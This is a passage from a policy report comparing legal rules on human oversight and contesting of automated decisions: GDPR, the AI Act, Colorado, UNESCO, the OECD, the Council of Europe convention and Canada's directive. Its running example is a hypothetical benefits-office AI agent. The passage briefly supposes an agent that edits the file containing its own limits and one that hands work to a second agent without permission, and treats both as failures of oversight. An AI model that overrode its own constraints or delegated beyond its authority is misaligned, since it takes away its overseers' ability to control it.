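Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. This makes it harder to claim that a clerk who merely confirms a score made the decision. The government may also specify in regulations whether particular kinds of involvement count, so a future minister could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

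The larger change is that organisations may now generally automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain subject to stricter conditions, close to the old ones. At a British benefits office, a simple housing claim could therefore fall under the permissive rule and a disability claim under the strict one.

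For a lender, the practical difference between the UK and EU rules may be modest. A lender in Lyon that automates its refusals would usually argue that automation is necessary for a contract. If that argument succeeded, it would owe its customers much the same rights as a lender in Leeds. But a court might reject the argument if the lender had enough staff to assess applications by hand.

### Will the EU follow?

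The European Commission tried to settle this question in November 2025, in a proposal known as the Digital Omnibus. (It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act.) The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted the article to state that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

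The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the change of structure. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to drop the change. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council presidency note from April, describes a later version that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. That version moves the Commission's point about contracts into the preamble, which would explain that automation need not be the only possible way to take the decision.

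This would still help the lender in Lyon. A preamble cannot override an article, but courts use it to interpret one, and many lenders' use of Article 22 depends on the word "necessary". Customers would then rely more on their right to contest a refusal and less on limits to when a company may automate decisions.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position and that final negotiations could start only once it had. The present Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

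### What a challenge needs in order to work

In Article 22, the ability to challenge a decision is a fallback for cases where no person decides. It can also serve on its own as a way to supervise a system, and the UNESCO, OECD and Council of Europe texts all include some version of it.

Suppose the benefits agent rejects a claim because it counted a single payment of holiday pay as regular monthly income. The claimant could correct this with one letter from an employer, but first has to know about the mistake, which requires being told of the decision and the system's part in it. According to the Dutch authority, Uber deactivated drivers without warning.

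The claimant also needs reasons specific enough to answer. A claimant told "We counted €1,900 received in March as monthly income" knows exactly which document to send, while one told only "Your income is too high" is likely to reply with a general complaint.

The letter then has to reach someone who can change the result. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary would probably repeat its mistake, and one who needs a manager's approval for every reversal will make few of them. The EDPS adds that staff with formal authority to overrule a system may hesitate to use it because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. As an example of scrutiny without power, it cites England's exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group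 could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Finally, the claimant needs enough time to find the employer's letter and a review that finishes before the rent is due. These needs can conflict. A one-week appeal deadline, for example, speeds up the process but excludes people in hospital.

Article 86 of the AI Act and Colorado's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* of 2026 provide different parts of this. The GDPR column covers solely automated decisions.

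| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 and related duties | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rights apply | No meaningful human involvement | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III | The system "materially influences" the decision |
| Notice | The organisation discloses that it uses automated decisions | The deployer tells people that it uses a high-risk system on them | A notice before use, which can be a prominent public one |
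| Reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | A plain-language description after an adverse outcome |
| Review by a person | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | No | On request, with exceptions |
| Time | One month to answer a request, with a possible extension of two months | No fixed period | 30 days for the description |

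### An explanation in the EU, a review in Colorado

Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Its main advantage over Article 22 is that it applies whether or not a person took part in the decision. A claimant in design A could demand an explanation even if the clerk had studied the file for an hour. Article 86 excludes high-risk systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

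But Article 86 does not oblige anyone to review the decision. A claimant who learns from the explanation that the agent miscounted the holiday pay must challenge the decision another way, such as through an ordinary benefits appeal. For public benefits this may be enough, because most countries already have such appeals. A rejected job applicant may have no option except a discrimination claim.

It is also unclear when people can start using the right. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main high-risk duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A deployer could therefore argue that no stand-alone system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027.

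Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, would have given people an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new Act starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

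The replacement gives consumers a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse outcome, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's summary. Adverse outcomes include refusals, terminations and materially worse terms. It covers public benefits, so a Colorado benefits office would have to offer this review even under design A if the agent's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. The Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing.

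The right has several limits. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that a business must provide the review only where doing so is commercially reasonable. Zweifel-Keegan notes that people can correct inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. A claimant could therefore have the holiday pay corrected, but not a "high risk" rating that the system derived from accurate data. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticises the Act because individuals cannot sue under it and it exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems.

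The attorney general also has to issue detailed rules by 1 January. The US Chamber of Commerce complains that the October draft goes beyond the statute and leaves businesses too little time (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but the Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding. Claimants also have reason to worry about the promise, because they cannot sue, and confirming every rejection after a two-minute review may be neither an egregious nor an intentional violation.

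California's rules let a business choose whether a person is involved before an automated decision or after it. The business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some uses, such as certain hiring tools.

### Is a right to challenge a form of oversight?

One argument for treating a right to challenge as oversight is that it directs human attention to disputed cases. At 40 appeals a day, the benefits office would need two and a half clerks to spend half an hour on each, compared with 21 to look briefly at every claim. The claimant can also supply the employer's letter, which the agent never had.

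A right to challenge also gives the claimant some control over the process. A supervisor works for the office and may share its interest in clearing the backlog, but a claimant can force the office to justify a decision even when nobody inside wants to review it. This fits the concern for human autonomy behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, because even someone who loses a fair appeal has been heard.

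Critics answer that a challenge comes after the harm and depends on people complaining. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 100 people a day and 20 of them appeal successfully. The other 80 go without money they are entitled to, and the office records only 20 errors. The process can also be slow. In the Uber case, the drivers' complaint reached the French authority in 2020, and the fine followed in 2026.

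Keeping the existing situation in place until the review is over can reduce the problem of timing. American courts dealt with this long before AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments before offering a hearing, because eligible people would have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. The Court weighed the person's potential loss, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need.

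Continuing a payment works only for someone who already receives one. For a new claimant, the office would have to make a provisional payment or review the case quickly.

Dependence on complaints is harder to fix. Organisations can complain on behalf of many people, as the French human rights league (Ligue des droits de l'Homme) did for 171 Uber drivers. Once a successful appeal has led a reviewer to the mistake about holiday pay, the office should also be able to search its records and find everyone else who lost money because of it. That would help many of the 80 who never wrote in, but neither Article 22 nor Article 86 expressly requires such a search. The office could also check a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

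Even so, individual challenges will rarely reveal some errors. Few people will challenge an overpayment, although the office may demand the money back a year later. Someone who receives a correct-looking rejection can't tell from one file that the agent rejects people with foreign qualifications twice as often as others. Seeing that pattern requires comparing many decisions.

The considerations in *Mathews* are a reasonable way to choose between the two models. For a phone contract at €10 a month, a good explanation and a prompt review are probably enough, since the customer can wait or switch companies. When a decision would cut off someone's only income, a person should examine it beforehand, or the payments should continue until a person has. The case for having a person decide first is strongest where nobody can undo the harm, as when police detain the wrong suspect. That case also depends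 on reviewers catching the system's errors in practice.

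## What do UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe ask for?

Of the three main international texts on AI, only UNESCO's recommendation tells governments to have a person make the decision when harm would be hard to undo. The OECD's recommendation focuses on whether people can step in. The Council of Europe's convention, the only one of the three that can bind states, contains no explicit duty of human oversight, although early drafts gave people a right to human review.

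All three texts mainly concern what governments should do, although UNESCO also offers its recommendation as guidance to companies and public bodies. For the benefits office, the question is therefore whether a country that ran it in a given way would be following each text.

### Four requirements in the UNESCO recommendation

UNESCO's recommendation contains four requirements on human oversight. Two are in paragraphs 35 and 36, which make up the principle "Human oversight and determination". The other two are in paragraph 26, on proportionality, and paragraph 38, on transparency. An office could meet any one of the four without meeting the rest.

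Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that a human being or one of the "existing legal entities" is always ethically and legally responsible for each stage of an AI system's life. The word "existing" seems to rule out creating a new kind of legal person to take the blame, and paragraph 68 adds that AI systems should not have legal personality themselves. A country would meet this requirement if its law made the benefits office liable for every decision its agent took, even if no employee ever looked at a claim.

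Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute to an error. If the agent gets a household's income wrong, the cause may be the tax authority's data, the supplier's software or the office's own instructions. Paragraph 42 bases responsibility on each organisation's role, and paragraph 43 calls for systems whose workings people can audit and trace. An office that kept no record of the agent's 30 actions per claim would struggle to show who caused the error.

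Paragraph 35 then widens the meaning of human oversight, which refers "thus not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". The "thus" is puzzling, because a country can make someone answerable for every decision without involving the public. Perhaps the drafters thought that the organisation responsible will answer for its mistakes only if outside institutions can make it do so.

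Other paragraphs describe some of what public oversight involves. Governments that acquire AI for sensitive purposes, including welfare, should let suitable oversight authorities monitor its social and economic effects. Public authorities should also assess whether adopting AI is appropriate. To do this, the benefits office could publish an assessment before buying the agent and have an independent authority examine the results every year.

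Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI because it works well, but the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. This concerns who delegates the work rather than who decides each claim. If a minister authorised the agent to decide housing claims for one year, the agent could decide all of them alone. But if a software update extended the agent to disability claims unnoticed, nobody at the office would have decided to cede control over those claims. The same problem would arise if the agent passed part of its work to a second agent without a person's permission to delegate.

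The same paragraph adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, but the recommendation doesn't explain when exceptions apply.

Paragraph 26 is stricter. It calls for "final human determination" where a decision's impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where life and death may be at stake, and it omits paragraph 36's qualifier "as a rule". Read literally, paragraph 36 could allow a car's automatic emergency brake as an exception, while paragraph 26 would require a person to make the final decision, too late to prevent a collision. UNESCO wants the recommendation read as a whole, so a sensible reader would probably apply the exception to both paragraphs.

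The meaning of a "final" human determination is also unclear. A clerk who hears an appeal makes the final decision in one sense, but that is little use to a family that has already lost its home. When the effects are irreversible, a person must therefore decide before they occur. A supervisor who could have stopped the agent would not be enough either, because if nobody reads a decision before it goes out, no human has made it. On this reading, paragraph 26 requires a human in the loop, but only for some decisions.

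How many decisions paragraph 26 covers depends on what "difficult to reverse" means. The office can reverse a wrongful rejection by paying the arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The paragraph could cover many of the agent's rejections if such consequences count, but would cover few if only the payment itself counts. The recommendation gives no test for deciding this. It is more definite about medicine, where paragraph 123 calls for humans always to take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. That would include even easily reversible decisions, such as the choice of a cream for a mild rash.

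Finally, paragraph 38 provides for review. People should know when AI has informed a decision, and they should have access to the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to make submissions to a "designated staff member" who can review and correct the decision. This applies to companies as well as public institutions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it would also help a claimant whose rejection a clerk had approved.

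Design C, in which the agent decides alone and claimants can appeal, would satisfy paragraph 38 if the office told claimants about the agent, gave them reasons and named a reviewer with the power to change the agent's decisions. But the recommendation sets no deadline and does not explicitly require the reviewer to reply.

The following arrangements show how an office could meet each requirement separately:

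| Requirement | Arrangement that would meet it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible (paragraph 35) | The law makes the office liable for everything the agent does | Nobody looks at any claim |
| People decide to cede control (paragraph 36) | A minister authorises the agent to decide housing claims for a year | Claimants have nobody to write to |
| A person makes the final determination (paragraph 26) | A clerk decides every case that could cost a family its home | Nobody reviews the other rejections |
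| A person can review the decision (paragraph 38) | A named official can correct any decision on request | The correction comes after the eviction |

Paragraph 127 includes a further right to a human, which applies to conversations. If an AI system imitates a person, users should be able to recognise this, refuse the interaction and ask for human intervention. A claimant could use this to speak to a person instead of the office's chatbot, but not to have a person decide the claim.

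### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for trustworthy AI, several of which refer to human involvement. In an OECD edition from before the May 2024 revision, principle 1.2 called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The current wording is "such as capacity for human agency and oversight".

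"Determination" suggests that a person settles the outcome, as the clerk does in design A. "Oversight" fits design B better, where a supervisor watches the agent and can halt it. The change moved the text away from UNESCO's "final human determination" and towards the language of the AI Act. The OECD gives no reason for the change. Its summary of the 2024 revision mentions that the principle now covers misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, but not the removal of "human determination".

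The practical effect is probably small, because both versions are weak. "Such as" makes human involvement one example of a safeguard, so an organisation could choose others. "Capacity" means people must be able to act, even if they never do. The safeguards need only suit the context and be consistent with the state of the art. A company whose agent acted too fast for anyone to follow could argue that close supervision was not yet technically possible. A critic could answer that the company should have given the agent less to do, and the text does not settle which is right.

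Under Principle 1.3, organisations should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The principle does not require anyone to hear the challenge or change the result. A benefits office could follow the principle on this point by sending a claimant a good explanation, even if it had no appeals procedure.

The 2024 revision also rearranged this principle. Previously, people were to be able to challenge an outcome based on "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. That phrase is now in a separate clause on understanding the output, which applies only "where feasible and useful". The clause on challenges no longer calls for plain language, but it applies without that qualification. The revision also added the sources of the data to the information that organisations should give. Knowing the source may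 be most useful to a claimant whose holiday pay the agent mistook for regular income.

The revision's most important addition, in principle 1.4, is that mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

The principle doesn't specify who must be able to do this. The background note printed before the recommendation describes the change as allowing for these steps "by human interaction", but the principle itself doesn't include those words. The OECD warns that additional material in the document does not necessarily reflect its members' official views, so the principle's wording should carry more weight. Under that wording, software that shut down the benefits agent whenever its rejection rate doubled might be enough.

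Such software can react within a second and does not get tired, but it would miss problems its designers had not thought of, such as a steady stream of wrong rejections that left the overall rate unchanged. The OECD asks readers to consider its principles as a whole, and principle 1.2 mentions human agency and oversight. An office that wanted to follow the spirit of the text would therefore have both an automatic stop and a person who could stop the system manually.

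"Safely" may be the hardest part of the clause to satisfy. If someone halts the agent after 17 of its 30 actions on a claim, the agent may have asked an employer for a payslip without recording the request. To stop the agent safely, the office needs a list of unfinished claims and someone to take them over. Decommissioning requires more, because the office must be able to work without the agent permanently. An office that had dismissed all its clerks could still switch the agent off, but 2,000 people a day would then get no decision.

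Under principle 1.5, organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's life cycle are accountable for its proper functioning, according to their roles. The principle resembles UNESCO's paragraph 35 but does not ban legal personality for AI.

Design B would follow the OECD's text fairly easily if claimants also received useful information, and even design C might do so with a good emergency stop. The OECD's digital policy committee must report on how governments are implementing the recommendation. Its next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years after that.

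### Oversight in the Council of Europe's convention

Article 8 of the convention is titled "Transparency and oversight". The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty gives "oversight" a much wider meaning than it has in Article 14 of the AI Act. It covers mechanisms, processes and frameworks for monitoring, evaluating and guiding activities at any stage of a system's life. Paragraph 63 lists examples such as laws, ethical guidelines, audits, certification, data protection authorities, public consultations and education programmes.

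Paragraph 64 adds that states could protect whistleblowers. Human oversight appears only in paragraph 65, which encourages, but does not require, states to ensure that AI systems have effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". According to a footnote, the drafters noted that human oversight has an important link with human determination and human agency. The passage therefore includes all three expressions that UNESCO and the OECD use.

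Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, distinguishes oversight under Article 8, which is supervision by institutions such as auditors and regulators, from human oversight, in which a person reviews, confirms or overrules individual outputs. A country with a competent regulator and regular audits could therefore comply with Article 8 even if nobody supervised the benefits agent from day to day. UNESCO's "inclusive public oversight" is close to Article 8 oversight, but UNESCO asks for it in addition to individual oversight.

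Article 9 requires states to have mechanisms that make those responsible for AI systems answerable for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe explains that actions and decisions should be traceable to specific individuals or entities. A state can meet this requirement without putting anyone in or on the loop, as is also true of UNESCO's paragraph 35.

### How the right to human review disappeared

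The convention's drafters had considered human oversight, which Amoroso traces through four years of preparatory work. In December 2020, a feasibility study by the committee then in charge listed sufficient human control and oversight among the essential principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, the committee's final paper proposed that the treaty should at least give people a right to human review of public-sector decisions made or informed by AI.

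The first drafts contained two separate rights. One was a right to have a person review a decision. The other was a right to know that one was dealing with a machine, together with an option, where appropriate, to deal with a person. The negotiators removed them in stages:

| Text | Human review of decisions | Option to deal with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 | A right, where AI took or substantially informed a decision affecting people's rights | Yes, where appropriate |
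| Draft of July 2023 | No longer among the safeguards | Yes, where appropriate |
| Draft of December 2023 | A mention of its importance, in brackets | Removed |
| Final text of 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The convention kept the right to know that one is dealing with a machine. A claimant who writes to the office's chatbot should therefore learn that it is a chatbot, but the convention does not entitle the claimant to talk to a person instead.

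Some within the Council of Europe objected to the removal. In March 2024 its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard for human review of automated decisions. In April its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged governments to put human review back into Article 15. The governments adopted the treaty in May without doing so.

The drafting group met behind closed doors, and its records don't give the reason for the decision. Amoroso cites press reports that non-European states pushed for softer language, and that the United States in particular opposed any binding words on human involvement. Critics saw this as a concession to get the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel to sign, which all four did. If the reports are right, the drafters gave the convention a wider reach by giving up one of the protections that its own preparatory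 committee had called a minimum.

### The remedies that remain

The two remaining articles cover challenges to AI decisions and fair procedures. Article 14 requires states to have accessible and effective remedies when the use of AI violates human rights. According to the Council of Europe, the people affected must receive enough information to challenge a decision made through an AI system or based substantially on it. They must also be able to challenge the use of the system itself and complain to a competent authority.

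Letting people challenge the system's use goes further than UNESCO's paragraph 38 and the OECD's principle 1.3, which concern a particular decision or output. A claimant could argue that the benefits office should not use its agent for disability claims at all, even if the agent had decided their own claim correctly. The complaint also goes to an authority, whereas UNESCO's designated staff member may work for the organisation that made the mistake. In some countries, public-interest organisations could also complain.

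However, states have a lot of freedom in applying these rights. The information duties cover only systems that significantly affect human rights, and only decisions that AI at least "substantially informed". The Council of Europe lets each state decide what counts as significant and as "substantially informed". For example, if a clerk considers a fraud score alongside ten other documents, governments might disagree about whether the score "substantially informed" the decision.

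States may also "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country that already has benefits tribunals may not need to create anything new. It would still have to check that claimants can get enough information about the agent to use the tribunals effectively.

Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives only one example, stating that the guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Designs A and C could both fit this description, provided the reviewers had the necessary competence, training and authority.

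Where appropriate, the system should also respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. The requirement for limits is particularly relevant to AI agents, which often have access to files and software settings. For example, if an office forbids its agent to reject claims without an income record, but the agent can edit the file containing that rule, the limit does not meet the requirement.

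### Does human rights law require human oversight anyway?

The explanatory report's example may mean that Article 15 makes human oversight compulsory after all. Amoroso first considers this possibility through treaty interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take into account a treaty's context, which can include a document that all the parties accepted in connection with the treaty. The explanatory report might qualify, because government experts helped to write it and no state seems to have objected to it.

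But the report opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so Amoroso treats it as a supplementary aid for places where the treaty's wording is unclear. Article 15 is unclear, but the report uses "should" and "for instance", so Amoroso concludes that human oversight is the preferred way to comply with the article, not a compulsory one. That seems right, especially since the negotiators removed a right to human review from the draft.

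Amoroso then tries another route, through human rights law in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must do more than refrain from violating rights. They must also have rules that minimise foreseeable risks to them.
2. AI systems make unpredictable errors, and when they take or substantially inform decisions about people, those errors put rights at risk.
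3. People fail in different ways from machines, because they understand what a decision means and what its consequences will be. They can therefore notice errors that the system cannot.
4. No technical safeguard, such as a system that checks itself, can currently replace this human judgement.
5. States therefore have a duty to require human oversight of such systems.

The first two steps are fairly secure. The cases behind the first step traditionally concern dangerous industries and environmental hazards, but extending it to AI by analogy is reasonable. A government that uses software to make decisions affecting whether people can pay their rent can foresee that some of those decisions will be wrong. Article 16 of the convention also requires states to assess and address such risks.

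The argument is also consistent with the explanatory report's statement that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, because Amoroso relies on existing ones. But the convention therefore adds little to the argument. The duty would apply to members of the European human rights system even without a treaty on AI. Canada, Japan and the United States do not belong to that system, so the duty would need another basis for them. Amoroso notes that other human rights bodies take a similar view of states' duties to prevent harm.

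Most of the difficulty is in the last three steps. The Council of Europe describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights as an obligation of result, which leaves states free to choose the means. A duty to reduce the risk of wrongful rejections therefore doesn't by itself require states to have people check them. Amoroso needs the fourth step, that no other means would work, to reach that conclusion.

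That factual claim may be true of some systems and false of others. The office could reduce wrongful rejections with a second, independently built system that looked for mistakes. It could also let the agent approve claims but not reject them, or keep paying people until their appeals were over. Amoroso responds that built-in limits may be necessary but are not enough, because someone must still be able to intervene while the system is running. This is persuasive for errors that nobody expected, but less so for well-understood errors that a simple rule prevents.

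The third step shows that people can notice different errors, but not that adding people reduces the total. Suppose the agent gets 100 of its 2,000 daily decisions wrong. If clerks correct 40 of these but also change 60 correct decisions into wrong ones, the office has 120 errors that day. A tired clerk may understand what a claim means to a family and still not judge it better. Amoroso accepts that people are fallible and that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of punishment can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. The duty would therefore have to require effective oversight, which is much harder for a state to prove than the presence of a clerk.

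In the fourth step, Amoroso also claims only that human judgement is irreplaceable "at present" and is likely to remain so for the foreseeable future. If automated checks became more reliable than people at finding wrongful rejections, the argument from risk would no longer support a duty to use people. The view that claimants deserve a human decision whatever the error rate would need a different argument, based on dignity or autonomy. Article 7 of the convention protects both, but Amoroso's case for a duty rests mainly on preventing errors.

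If an AI system's mistakes could seriously and irreversibly harm someone, and no other safeguard reliably prevents them, a state that requires no human check is probably failing in its existing duties. This conclusion is close to UNESCO's paragraph 26. It is narrower, and easier to defend, than a general duty of human oversight for every system that affects human rights. Even a general duty might change little, since the explanatory report accepts review after the decision as a form of human oversight.

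### Who has joined the convention?

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). By mid-June, no one else had ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty register lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Ukraine and, most recently, Albania (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). No EU member state has signed separately.

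The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the organisation's secretary general. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

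Once in force, the convention will cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, so the benefits office could not avoid it by hiring a contractor to run the agent. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Research is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

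For other private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations or take other suitable measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply them by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute.

Amoroso notes that the explanatory report describes human oversight in almost the same words as the AI Act's preamble, probably because the European Commission took part in both negotiations and wanted to keep the texts aligned. A bank in the EU that uses AI to assess loan applications would therefore look mainly to Articles 14 and 26 of the Act to find out what human oversight the convention involves. The EU has postponed those articles for stand-alone systems, so the bank has until December 2027 to comply with them, even if the convention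 enters into force sooner.

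## How do national frameworks define oversight?

Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a government system scores high enough on a risk questionnaire. US federal agencies can choose whatever oversight suits the system, but must generally offer people an appeal. South Korea requires businesses to supervise certain AI systems. Singapore advises organisations on when an AI agent should wait for approval, and China's ethics norms call for people to be able to stop AI at any time. Of these, only the South Korean duty comes from an Act of parliament.

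### Canada: four levels of impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts government systems into four levels by the harm their decisions could do. It took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. In the 2023 version, the levels work as follows:

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who makes the decision | Who must approve the system |
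|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

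Levels III and IV also require "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process". Design A, in which a clerk approves each of the benefits agent's decisions, meets the requirement for a final human decision but may not meet this one. To meet both, the office might also have a clerk confirm the household's income before the agent works out the payment. The directive doesn't specify how many of these points a system needs or where they should be.

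The approval column covers a different human decision, whether to use the system at all. This resembles UNESCO's principle that people should decide when to cede control, but Canada names the official who must make the decision.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and to any system that makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an officer make one. The software need not be AI, and an officer's final approval does not exempt it. The directive covers a tool that summarises a claimant's file for the officer who decides eligibility, whereas Colorado exempts some tools of this kind. It does not cover a program that checks whether an applicant is over 18 if the regulations clearly set that age limit, because the program does not replace anyone's judgment.

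### How a Canadian system gets its level

Departments work out the level with an online questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes. The calculation has four steps:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about what it has done to manage the risk, worth up to 77 points.
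3. If it earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. It converts the result to a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose the benefits agent scores 92 points for risk. That is 54% of the maximum, so the agent is at Level III and a person must make every final decision. If the office also earns 62 points for managing risk, the agent's score falls to 78.2, or 46%. The agent is then at Level II and may decide alone. Those 62 points would also move an agent with any risk score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

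This makes the deduction very valuable to a department that wants to save money on clerks. Some of the measures that earn it, such as good audit trails and checks on data quality, should make errors rarer or easier to find. But they don't make an eviction easier to reverse, and one of the main reasons to have a person make a decision is that it is hard to reverse. The office could also reach 62 points without consulting anyone, since consultations account for only 10 of the 77.

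However, a department can't lower its level by adding the clerk, or taking any other measure, that the level requires. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take a similar approach.

The level also depends heavily on factors other than what happens to the claimant. Questions about the type of decision and its impact are worth up to 60 points together, questions about data are worth 55, and questions about the project, the system and the algorithm are worth the remaining 54. A system that earned all 60 points for its decision and impact, and none elsewhere, would score 36% and be at Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a simple program using clean data could make very harmful decisions and still fall short of Level III.

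Another weakness is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. For questions about managing risk, this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. For questions about the risk itself, not knowing makes the system look safer. An office that never asked how its supplier's agent reached its outputs might therefore get a lower level than one that asked and received a worrying answer.

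The department must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final results. From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's guide, upgrading a system's analytical capabilities counts as a significant change, but routine maintenance does not. A benefits office that gave its agent a much stronger underlying model would probably need to assess it again.

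### Does the Canadian directive bind anyone?

Departments must follow the directive, but claimants have no right to enforce it. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that the Treasury Board can put pressure on departments through their funding, and that the responsible assistant deputy minister is the official most likely to be held accountable for a breach. The directive requires departments to tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision, but creates no new remedy. If a Level III claim were rejected without a human making the decision, the claimant would have to rely on an ordinary appeal or general administrative law.

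Mabkhout also doubts that departments have widely followed the directive. A public register lists more than 400 AI systems from 42 institutions, but departments had published only 32 impact assessments by 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the register includes systems still under study and others that make no decisions about people. Even so, 32 is a small number, given that the directive has required these assessments since its first version.

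The directive has been revised several times, most recently in 2025. Mabkhout reports that the 2025 version still requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, and objects that it does nothing about automation bias. A clerk could comply with the wording by approving whatever the agent recommends.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of amendments proposed before that revision, partly addressed this problem. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override it. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could also override decisions. This would move the lower levels from something like design C, where a person gets involved only if someone appeals, towards design B, where a supervisor can intervene.

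The proposal would also have departments record each override and use the records to find problems. A year without overrides would give an auditor a reason to check some files, though it wouldn't prove that the clerks were careless.

### United States: oversight that suits the system

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf, leaves more to each agency. Its director set out the current rules for civilian uses in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21.

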